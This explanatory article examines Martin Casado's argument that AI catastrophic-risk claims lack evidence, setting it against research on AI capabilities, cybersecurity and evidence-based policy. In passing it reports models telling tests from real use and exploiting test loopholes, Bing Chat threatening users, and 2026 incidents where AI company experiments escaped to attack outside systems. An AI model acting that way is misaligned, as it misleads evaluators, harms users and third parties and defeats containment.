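# Martin Casado's claim that AI existential-risk arguments lack evidence

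## Who Martin Casado is and what evidence he asks for

Martin Casado is a general partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and one of the best-known opponents of laws meant to prevent catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, executives and campaigners think that future AI systems could cause mass death or enormous damage (catastrophic risk), or could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects (existential risk). Many of them want governments to set safety rules for the companies that build the largest models. Casado thinks these fears are speculation and that lawmakers should write new rules only after research has shown how AI's dangers differ from those of existing software.

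He came to the subject as an engineer. According to the notes for *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a January 2026 episode of his firm's podcast, AI + a16z, he worked on large simulations for the US Department of Defense and then on networking and cybersecurity with the intelligence agencies. He began a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2003 and helped pioneer software-defined networking there, which uses central software instead of individual switches to control where data travels. He co-founded Nicira to sell the technology, and VMware bought the company in 2012 for about $1.26 billion.

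Casado now leads a16z's infrastructure team, which has invested heavily in AI. Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, a podcast interview from February 2026, introduces him as a backer of many of the most aggressive AI model companies. *A16z’s Martin Casado* (Dotan, 2026) reports that two of the team's investments, Cursor and OpenRouter, were acquired within four days of each other, and that OpenRouter returned more than fifty times the money in two years. The firm raised another $1.1 billion for AI infrastructure that August, according to *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026). "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias, right?" Casado said at a conference covered in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). His stake doesn't refute his argument, but it is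 a reason to look closely at where he puts the burden of proof, because that determines who may keep building while the research is under way.

Casado became a public figure in AI policy through the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to test for catastrophic dangers and reduce them, and let the state sue those who failed. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to rules that depend on a model's size and ignore where people deploy it, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Brice reports that Casado called SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills before American legislatures that year because of its liability provisions, which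 he feared would amount to policing software developers.

### Three claims in one

Casado has changed the wording of his position little since December 2023, when he submitted evidence to a US Senate forum on AI. In that submission, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) complained that people were predicting the end of humanity "with minimal or no data to substantiate their claims". In 2024 he debated the podcast host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, and said there was "literally 0 indication" that AI differed in kind from other software. He said he would discuss special rules once somebody had "even a shred of evidence" that AI would behave as no computer system had before. That December, in a Fortune article, *a16z partner Martin Casado*, Casado (2024) wrote that talk of AI's added risk was "still very much based on research questions and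 hypotheticals". Asked again on his firm's podcast in January 2026, he said that nobody had shown a risk absent from today's computer systems.

Casado combines three claims in these statements. The first, that nobody has evidence of catastrophic risk, is about the state of research. The second, that AI is just more software, is about what kind of technology it is. The third, that legislators should leave development alone for now, is about policy, and it doesn't follow from the other two without the added premise that the default should be to let people build when evidence is missing.

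A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might agree that the evidence for catastrophe is thin and still want safety tests, because the burden of testing is small compared with the harm of extinction. Someone else might think AI is radically new but not expect a catastrophe. A third person could agree that AI is ordinary software and conclude that ordinary software needs stricter rules.

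Casado also sometimes treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. In the Fortune article, a few lines after complaining of hypotheticals, he says that "AI appears to be tremendously safe" and cites cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. These are good reasons to want AI, but they concern how well narrow systems perform on average, and a catastrophe would be a very rare event involving a very different system. He made a worse mistake in his Senate statement, which said that recent advances had "solved" the problem of AI models being black boxes whose reasoning nobody can explain. He offered no data for this, and researchers are still working on the problem three years later.

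### The test, worked through on phishing

Casado has never set out his test as a numbered procedure, but his article and interviews yield four steps:

1. Take existing computer systems, and the laws that already govern them, as the baseline.
2. Find out by research what AI adds to the danger.
3. Show that current law cannot deal with the addition.
4. Only then write a new rule, aimed at the gap.

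AI's marginal risk is the risk it adds over the baseline. One example is phishing, which Labenz raised in The Cognitive Revolution interview. Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money, and spear phishing messages are tailored to one victim. Labenz had tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release and found that it could spear phish convincingly. He asked whether Meta should bear any legal liability if it released an open model, one that anybody may download and run, that would do the same on request.

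Fraud is already bad without AI. Fraudsters have long researched their victims and written to them by hand, and Casado tells a story about how little they need AI. While he was in Japan, someone with a muffled voice phoned his parents, claimed to be him and said he was in prison. His father was on his way out the door with $10,000. Casado first blamed a deepfake, but the police told him that they knew the gang and that the voice was human.

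The next step is to show what AI adds. Suppose a fraudster can write 20 tailored emails a day and one in a hundred works, which means one victim every five days. If a model lets the same person send 2,000 emails of the same quality a day, there are 20 victims a day. These figures are invented, and a real study would have to measure both success rates and costs, but they show the form the evidence would take. They also show a difficulty with the test, because it is unclear whether a hundred times as much of the same crime would satisfy it.

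Casado took the term "marginal risk" from academics. The usual source is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. By that definition, a hundredfold rise in fraud caused by open models would be a large marginal risk. In his Fortune article, Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". The same rise in fraud would not count under his definition, however many people it ruined, because fraud is not a new class of risk. This test is much harder to pass, and Casado does not mention that he has changed it.

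He has a strong answer at the third step, because fraud is illegal under current law whoever or whatever drafts the email. An advocate of new rules would have to show that the law fails in practice, perhaps because the senders are abroad or the police cannot keep up with the volume. Casado himself told Labenz that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be liable unless it trained the tool for crime. He compared language models with Nmap and Metasploit, programs that find weaknesses in computer systems. Both criminals and defenders use these programs, and the authorities went after the criminals.

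Casado did make a concession. Labenz asked whether companies selling AI agents that phone people and hold whole conversations unaided should have to make the agents refuse plainly criminal requests. "I think that's totally fair," Casado said, but he then limited this to products whose primary use is crime.

### The internet as precedent

Casado argues mostly from history, especially that of the internet, which he knows best. The Morris worm of 1988 was a program that copied itself from machine to machine. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) says it spread across the early network "like a wildfire". Such a program could not have existed without a network to cross, so the technology had created a new risk. Nuclear deterrence had rested on each side having as much to lose as the other, but with computer networks the country that adopted them most became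 the most exposed. Casado says this asymmetry changed America's defence posture. Even so, he told Labenz, the conclusion after years of argument was that "you regulate the applications" and leave the underlying computer science alone.

His colleagues at a16z have turned this into the firm's policy. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that Congress put no burdens on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol for moving data across networks, and that lawmakers punish people who attack others with hammers without dictating how hammers are made. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, says in the AI + a16z episode that writing malware is not a crime, but sending it to compromise other people's computers is. Casado adds that a law on development has to describe what it covers, and because AI has no settled definition, drafters either leave loopholes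 or cover nearly all software. He also rejects thresholds based on computing power, which he says has no correlation with danger.

The precedent is good evidence that a society can regulate uses and still get a very valuable technology, but it is less clear-cut than Casado makes it sound. Governments regulate cars, aircraft and medical devices before anyone uses them, and all three contain a lot of software. Casado replies that those rules belong to the setting in which the software runs. That reply works for a braking system but less well for a general model, whose developers, as Labenz said, often don't know what it can do even when they release it. Casado's response to Labenz was that nobody understood the internet either. He has also endorsed at least one exception. In the Fortune article, he credits export limits on computer chips, which restrict what people can build, with "limited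 but likely positive outcomes".

Casado cites worms taking out hospital computers as part of the emergency that lawmakers faced calmly. The most famous case, the WannaCry attack, came in 2017, nearly thirty years after the Morris worm, when the policy of punishing harmful uses was long settled. Perhaps the attack shows that societies can absorb such damage, but it also shows that going after criminals did not prevent it.

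In 2024 Casado could say that AI had produced nothing like the worms. By November 2026 his own firm was warning in its newsletter that AI had revived the emergency conditions of earlier eras of cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI reviving an earlier era of cyberattacks* (2026). The research his second step calls for is still scarce. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research group GovAI, models how AI might help attackers build worms like WannaCry, and notes that there are few published models of how AI's hacking skills would turn into harm.

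### Two alarms that failed

Casado offers two cases in the Fortune article as evidence that people worry too easily. One is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. He writes that many people "decried" it as too dangerous to release, and that much stronger models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He is right about the outcome. OpenAI published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and no disaster followed. But his history is a little off, because the main party calling for caution was OpenAI itself, and plenty of AI researchers mocked the company for making a fuss. OpenAI was also worried about fake news, spam and phishing, and had not predicted a catastrophe. GPT-2 is a fair example of a lab overestimating misuse in the short run, but it is very little evidence of what a system thousands of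 times larger could do.

The other case is the US presidential election of 2024, which some people expected deepfakes to skew. Less than six weeks after the vote, Casado wrote that he had not seen "a single meaningful example" of this. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire did receive calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to skip the state's primary. But Casado's claim was about the presidential result, and it has held up because nobody has shown that fakes changed that result.

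Casado is right about both alarms, with a quibble over the first. But two failed alarms that he chose himself are a poor measure of how reliable warnings about AI are, because measuring that would also require counting the warnings that came true.

### What his academic sources recommend

Casado says that his view "is not just my perspective" and that respected experts share it, which is largely true. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that past studies mostly failed to assess the marginal risk. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by seventeen academics, also starts from the view that scientific understanding is limited. On the proposal's Stanford RegLab page, the academics warn that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could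 do more harm than good. They include Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Casado cites constantly. "There’s a madness about AI regulation," Song said when she shared a stage with Casado in December 2024.

The academics disagree with Casado about how to respond to uncertainty about the risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the framework by Kapoor and colleagues, the last of which requires analysts to state their uncertainty and assumptions. Casado's version has no such step, and he treats uncertainty about the risk as a reason to leave the law unchanged. The framework deals only with people misusing open models. It doesn't cover an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes, which is what many of the people Casado is answering fear most.

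The seventeen academics ask for five things: a better understanding of AI's risks, more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, monitoring for harm after release, defences against the risks that researchers identify, and less division in the field. Transparency about development goes well beyond regulating use alone. The academics set a "high evidentiary standard", but only for "highly committal policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critique of this way of thinking, quotes that passage next to one from Casado, who wants strong evidence before any departure from "the existing regulatory regime".

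The gap has widened since. Writing in Science the following year, many of the same people argued that policy should also help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed this up (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*). Li co-led and Song advised the group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025). Its recommendations informed SB 53, the law California passed in place of the vetoed bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

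Casado told Labenz that AI companies "should do whatever they want" about voluntary safety commitments, and that regulators should not impose those commitments on everyone else. Because the companies hold most of the evidence, this position and his test together mean that the public has to wait for research that depends on what the companies choose to share.

### What would change his mind

Casado came closest to saying what proof would be enough in the January 2026 episode of AI + a16z. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had asked him where development ends and use begins. If someone could show that a method of building AI was itself damaging, Casado said, "you'd say don't do that". He asked his colleagues to imagine a system that "you couldn't contain", and a demonstration that "there is a risk that doesn't exist with today's computer system". Then, he said, "you may have the conversation"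 about treating it as something entirely new.

This condition commits him to something, but it is less definite than it sounds. "Today's" computer systems already include today's AI, so the baseline rises with every release, and a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, might never meet the condition. Casado also did not say whether a laboratory demonstration would be enough or whether a system would first have to escape.

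## Why he doubts that AI could be catastrophic, and what has happened since

Casado argues that evidence of catastrophe is missing, and in his 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution he also gave technical reasons for doubting that AI will ever be dangerous enough to need rules of its own. He ran physics simulations in the nuclear weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory before moving to computer networking, and most of his reasons come from those two fields. The host, Nathan Labenz, spent an hour on them before either man discussed regulation, because he thought their policy views followed from what each expected AI to become.

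### Common cases and rare ones

Casado relied most on the claim that the world is heavy-tailed. He gave the example of Google searches, where perhaps 90% repeat common queries, but most distinct queries are ones that hardly anyone makes. In a heavy-tailed set of tasks, rare cases may make up a small share of the total volume but most of the distinct cases a system has to handle.

He then asked Labenz to imagine a start-up whose chatbot answers 90% of IT support tickets. The bot removes less than 90% of the work, because 85% of the tickets are password resets, which are easy to automate and were never much work, and people still have to deal with half of the distinct problems. Out of 1,000 tickets, the bot answers 850 resets and 50 of the other 150, leaving 100 for the staff. (If those 150 were all different, the staff would be left with two-thirds of them, so Casado's "half" assumes that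 some repeat.) Whatever the exact share, he is right that a single success rate can hide which tasks a system fails at, and those may be the expensive ones.

He tied this to the way language models work. As he describes it, a model averages over its training text, so it gets less accurate where examples are sparse, which he summed up as "distribution in, distribution out". He expected AI agents to get about 80% of the way and then stall, as self-driving cars had after nearly $100 billion of investment. He thought both would stay stalled until people changed websites and streets to suit them. Some of those changes have begun, and a16z now runs articles on what gets a product "found, chosen, and used by agents".

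Labenz agreed that this was a fair description of AI in 2024 but doubted that it was a limit. He pointed to Evo, a model that learned to predict the DNA of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Researchers altered a gene and checked whether the model assigned a lower probability to the sequence that followed. A sharp drop suggested that the organism needed the gene, although nobody had trained the model to identify essential genes. Evo had apparently learned something about the world that it could not have copied from human writing. Casado accepted that models can do this in specialised fields but denied that the skill would carry over to everything else.

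Since then AI has become able to do far more than reset passwords. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Long tasks are full of small surprises, so a system that could handle only common cases would not keep succeeding at longer ones.

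Progress in mathematics also challenges Casado's view. a16z lists an episode in which he and two colleagues discuss what recent breakthroughs in AI and mathematics reveal about where the technology is heading. In a 2024 interview, he had said there was "0 indication" that models working in language would be good at new things, but he exempted "axiomatic" areas such as chess, where fixed rules narrow the search. That exemption partly defends his claim, because mathematics is the purest example of such an area, and breakthroughs there are weak evidence of how AI will handle real-world problems that lack fixed rules.

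Casado still has good evidence on his side in messier settings. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America explains that the method works less well when nobody can say exactly what counts as success or when the answer takes a long time to arrive, as when a scientist picks what to study next. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the academics who defined marginal risk, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

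AI still struggles with the long tail of unusual cases, then, but it is improving quickly. Its failures there are also less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. A chatbot that fails at half of all unusual requests would make a poor employee, but it could still help an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs only one success. Casado's argument works better against scenarios in which an AI system has to carry out a long plan with many unfamiliar steps and gets no second chance after a mistake.

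### Simulating the world

Labenz suggested that developers might train one model on data about biology, weather, materials and much else until it understood the world at every scale. Casado answered that understanding the rules of a system is not enough to predict it. Many physical systems are nonlinear and chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, for example, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days. He gave the example of two liquids of different densities, one on top of the other. Physicists know roughly what the swirls will look like when the liquids are disturbed, but after decades of work they cannot predict the details.

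Casado said people had overrated simulation before, when officials worried that Saddam Hussein would use PlayStations to simulate nuclear weapons, as if being able to simulate one thing gave someone runaway power. He thought AI would be only the next useful step in simulation, and he expected it to be much less efficient than code written for the purpose. But he told Labenz he would change his mind if models could simulate such systems "for a period of time longer than normal simulation".

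Weather forecasting is a good test, since the atmosphere is chaotic and Casado mentioned a limit of about 15 days. Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics step by step across a grid. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast did better on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. ECMWF put its own AI model into daily service in February 2025. By the centre's account, the model beats the physics-based one by up to 20% on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make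 a forecast.

Casado was therefore wrong about efficiency, at least in this field and leaving aside one-off training. But these systems haven't clearly met his condition, because they mostly improve forecasts over the usual period and do not extend it much. In *Testing the limit of atmospheric predictability with a machine learning weather model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) got useful forecasts from Google's GraphCast more than 30 days ahead. However, they found the right starting conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed, which forecasters can't know in advance, so this isn't yet a real month-long forecast. Their result suggests that poor measurements may be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

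There is also good evidence for "distribution in, distribution out". In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from a model's training data and then tested the model on storms of that strength. It badly underestimated them. It did much better when its training data included strong storms from a different ocean, so it could generalize between regions but not from weak storms to very strong ones. AI forecasts also depend on the older physics-based models, which helped produce the historical record used for training.

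Labenz's best reply was that people get things done without simulating the universe. They look at their surroundings, choose a next step and then choose another, and how much they achieve depends on how good those choices are. He argued that an AI system that chose better than people do would be powerful even if it couldn't predict the weather. Casado responded that anything acting in the physical world has to simulate it, because it must know what happens if someone throws a rock at it.

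Labenz's argument is stronger. People dodge rocks using rough shortcuts, and no law of physics prevents machines from doing the same. The computational limits Casado describes also apply to humans, so they cannot show that AI will stay below human level. They do count against scenarios in which a superintelligent system foresees everything. But much of the harm people worry about, such as fraud or attacks on computer networks, doesn't require simulating the physical world.

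### Exponential growth

Having worked on nuclear weapons, Casado takes very seriously the danger of simple mechanisms that feed on themselves. In a bomb, each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms. Viruses make copies that make more copies. He told Labenz that computer systems had never behaved like this and that there was no indication they ever would. He added that good theoretical studies, which he didn't name, had ruled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones that then speed up the next round.

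The first of these claims seems inconsistent with the worms he likes to cite, since every copy of a worm makes more copies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that a worm released that January initially doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Casado likes to say that every apparent exponential is really a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out, and Slammer's growth did flatten as it ran out of machines. But epidemics and nuclear explosions flatten out too, and how much damage they do first is what matters. Labenz made a similar point about AI with the old joke about two men and a bear, in which each man only has to outrun the other. AI progress could still level off above human ability.

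Casado has a better objection to self-improvement. He said people draw a box with an arrow looping back into it and call it a virtuous cycle without checking for diminishing returns. Suppose AI becomes twice as capable in a year, the better AI makes the next doubling take six months, and the one after takes three. If that continued, every later doubling would happen within two years of the start, so the pattern would have to break at some point. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the last because the easy discoveries have been made, progress keeps slowing down. AI helps to build AI in both cases, so someone has to measure which one is real.

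*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study of how much AI is speeding up model development at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

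These numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic therefore had reasons to welcome a finding that its products were speeding up its research.

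People who accept the estimate still disagree about what it means. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, as she argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, and finds it only plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. Eight months before the METR study, Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden take-off, which is close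 to what Casado would say.

The estimate may also leave out the hardest part of research. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Designing a useful evaluation is an example of such work, and METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models produced.

So Casado can no longer say that there is no sign of AI improving AI, but he can still say that nobody has shown the process running by itself or making each round come faster than the last. He has since taken up the subject in an episode listed by a16z, in which he and the founders of MakerMaker.AI try to separate the popular term from the reality.

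### Nothing like the worms

Casado's remaining argument is that AI has done nothing to match the early worms. He told Labenz that AI's critics were worrying about "theoretical threats" such as bioweapons. He repeated the comparison with the worms in September 2026, in *Databricks CEO on AI Pacing, Cyber Risk, and the Enterprise*. There he and his colleague Sarah Wang talked to Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, about AI risk, recursive self-improvement and cybersecurity.

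The best experiment on biology so far supports him. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory and randomly gave some of them AI models while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others finished the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. This is the kind of study needed to apply his marginal-risk test. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also tested only novices, using mid-2025 models that are now well out of date.

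Developments in cybersecurity point against his view. The FBI warned in early December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, write on the site of Casado's own firm, a16z, that turning a software flaw into a working attack used to take scarce skill but became easy in 2025 and 2026, and that repairs have not sped up to match. In October, attackers were trying to exploit two serious flaws in PHP, a language behind much of the web, four days before the public heard of them. Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, compares the mood among security teams with 2002, when people kept finding dangerous flaws in the software that ran the internet.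 Lackey writes that flaws serious enough to need an emergency response used to turn up every several years and are starting to feel less exceptional, but calls the repetition good news. Casado could agree, since he has always said that the internet survived those years without rules on development. But he can't go on treating AI as having no equivalent of that period's emergencies.

Ezra and Zhang describe an old kind of attack that has become much cheaper. That could be a large marginal risk as Kapoor and colleagues use the term, but it does not count as a new risk under Casado's stricter definition.

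The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to reconcile with his view because they began inside AI companies. Their experiments led to attacks on government websites and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The Hugging Face attack came from an OpenAI experiment. Casado's January condition, a system that "you couldn't contain" or a risk new to computers, was hypothetical when he set it, but by that summer a company's experiment had reached someone else's computers.

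That is a failure of containment, but a lapse in one experiment does not show that nobody can contain the system. The incidents are even weaker evidence that the risk is new, because the history Casado takes as his baseline already includes the Morris worm, an experiment that got loose and attacked strangers' computers. Morris, a graduate student, said he had not meant it to do damage, and a court convicted him under an existing computer fraud law. However, Morris wrote the instructions his worm followed, whereas the developers of an AI agent may not know beforehand what it will try, as Labenz argued in 2024.

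On a strict reading, the incidents don't meet his January condition, though they come much closer to it than anything he faced in 2024. They do not seem to have changed his mind, since he made his September remarks after them. But a16z broadcast an episode about an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack and what it revealed about large groups of AI agents. Theo Jaffee, rather than Casado, hosted the episode, and the guest was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

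## The case for acting before harm is demonstrated

The incidents of summer 2026 provided some of the evidence Casado had asked for, but only after AI systems had reached other people's computers. Safety advocates worry about disasters that would leave nobody able to repair the damage or learn from it, as engineers could after these incidents.

Advocates of acting early argue from three premises: some harms cannot be reversed, AI may improve faster than legislatures can pass laws, and the only conclusive proof that a new kind of disaster can happen is the disaster itself. If all three are true, lawmakers who wait for conclusive proof will get it too late to prevent the harm.

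Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, have made this case together with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they published in Science in 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. It noted that the world took decades to confront climate change and said that AI might not allow so long. Their 22 co-authors included Dawn Song, whom Casado likes to cite. Ten years earlier, Russell had argued against waiting in an essay with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. The four wrote that if aliens told us they would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly tell them to call when they got here. In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig told California's leaders in a letter that SB 1047 was the bare minimum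 for effective regulation.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told Representative Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) that the bill was about new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids or banks, harms that would be catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". He complained that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. He wrote that legislators would never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards. Earlier, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he had said that neither Y Combinator nor Casado's firm, a16z, had offered a realistic alternative for reducing the risk. a16z (2024) replied a month later that the bill would miss its goals and hinder innovation.

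The third premise is the weakest. Evidence comes in degrees, and laboratory trials, safety tests and near misses can all show, before a disaster happens, that one is more or less likely. Casado asks for research, which doesn't require anyone to have died. But he has never said how much research would be enough, so his critics can reasonably suspect that in practice only a disaster would convince him.

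### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma by itself favours neither side.

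One argument against waiting is that another year of testing won't necessarily bring better evidence. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Several companies faced the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. The laboratory trial of 153 novices later found no significant benefit from models of that period. Perhaps the safeguards were unnecessary, but the companies had to decide before anyone had run the trial.

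### What a high bar does in practice

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating AI makes that proof harder to get. A company that expects regulation only after someone proves a danger has little reason to look for one. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies against recording dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in court.

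The three also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". With ozone and global warming, scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

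These cases show that an industry can demand evidence in bad faith, but they are a weaker guide to AI. The US Surgeon General had already reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were denying data that existed, whereas Casado says the data on AI catastrophe do not exist. The selection of cases is also biased, because it includes only warnings that turned out to be right, and Casado's is biased the other way because both of his examples were false alarms.

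Their proposal is better than their account of history. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which is much of what Casado wants. But they think it is also a reason to pass process rules now, because those produce information. They list fifteen goals, including a register of the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully achieved one, a national AI institute.

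Advocates of acting early answer the complaint about paperwork by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most burdensome steps. That won't reassure a start-up that has made no such promise, and Casado says he worries that rules will burden start-ups and academics disproportionately. A threshold that exempts small developers would address most of this concern, but Casado rejects the usual threshold, which is based on computing power.

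### A worked example

A safeguard is worth having if

probability of disaster × share of that risk it removes × loss > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that anyone can download, and lawmakers consider making it wait a year for testing. In this example, which uses invented figures, the delay would cost $1 billion in lost benefits, and the tests would catch half of all dangerous models. Because nobody could recall the copies, a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage a year for ten years, or $200 billion in total.

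The delay is worth its $1 billion cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. At 2%, the delay saves an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $2 billion. At 0.2%, it saves only $200 million.

If the company keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off after the first bad year, the possible loss falls to $20 billion.

| Chance the model is dangerous | Expected saving if nobody can recall it | Expected saving if the company can switch it off |
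|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $2 billion |

If the company could reverse the release, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 10%. Because it can't, the delay is worthwhile above 1%. Economists would say that the delay has option value, because the company can still publish the model next year if the tests go well, but can't unpublish it. If nobody learned anything from the tests, the delay would save nothing, however dangerous the model was.

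### The cost of caution

Casado thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is close to zero, and a16z in effect told Wiener in its letter that SB 1047 would remove almost none of the risk. Casado also makes a moral argument. He told The Cognitive Revolution that restricting AI out of fear of an undemonstrated danger was "almost like a moral bad", because people would do less good as a result. He thinks the universe "seems pretty destined on killing us" and that technology is the main defence. On this view, delaying AI also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that it would have helped to find.

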